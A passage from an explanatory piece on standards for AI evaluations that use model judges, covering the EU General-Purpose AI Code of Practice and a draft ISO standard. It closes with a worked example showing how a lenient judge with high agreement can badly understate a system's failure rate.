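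The Network also points to a stricter text for developers of general-purpose models, the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. Its safety and security chapter requires developers to show that their evaluations have internal and external validity and that others can reproduce them. Internal validity means that a result reflects the property under test and not a flaw in the method. An assessor could argue that a test lacks internal validity if nobody has measured the judge's errors, though the three requirements don't set a limit for those errors. The code would not cover a shop that merely uses a general-purpose model in its chatbot.

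The Network sets no minimum accuracy for a judge, and Lagonsin reports none in Google's advice. The draft of ISO/IEC 24029-3 requires a threshold, fixed in advance, for the tested system's failure rate but not for the judge's errors. The Network acknowledges that the acceptable balance of errors depends on the purpose. For example, a company that screens job applicants may care more about missing strong candidates or about letting weak ones through. The Network doesn't apply the same reasoning to judges, although a tester also has to weigh a judge's missed failures against its false alarms.

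If guidance sets no minimum standard for judges, a tester can follow it with a very poor one. Suppose a tester uses a lenient judge that never raises a false alarm but catches only 20% of failures, and truthfully reports its 96% agreement with people on a representative sample. The tester then runs the judge on 1,000 new replies, 50 of them unacceptable, and keeps all the logs. The reported failure rate would be 1.0%, with a 95% interval from about 0.5% to 1.8%, although the true rate is 5%.
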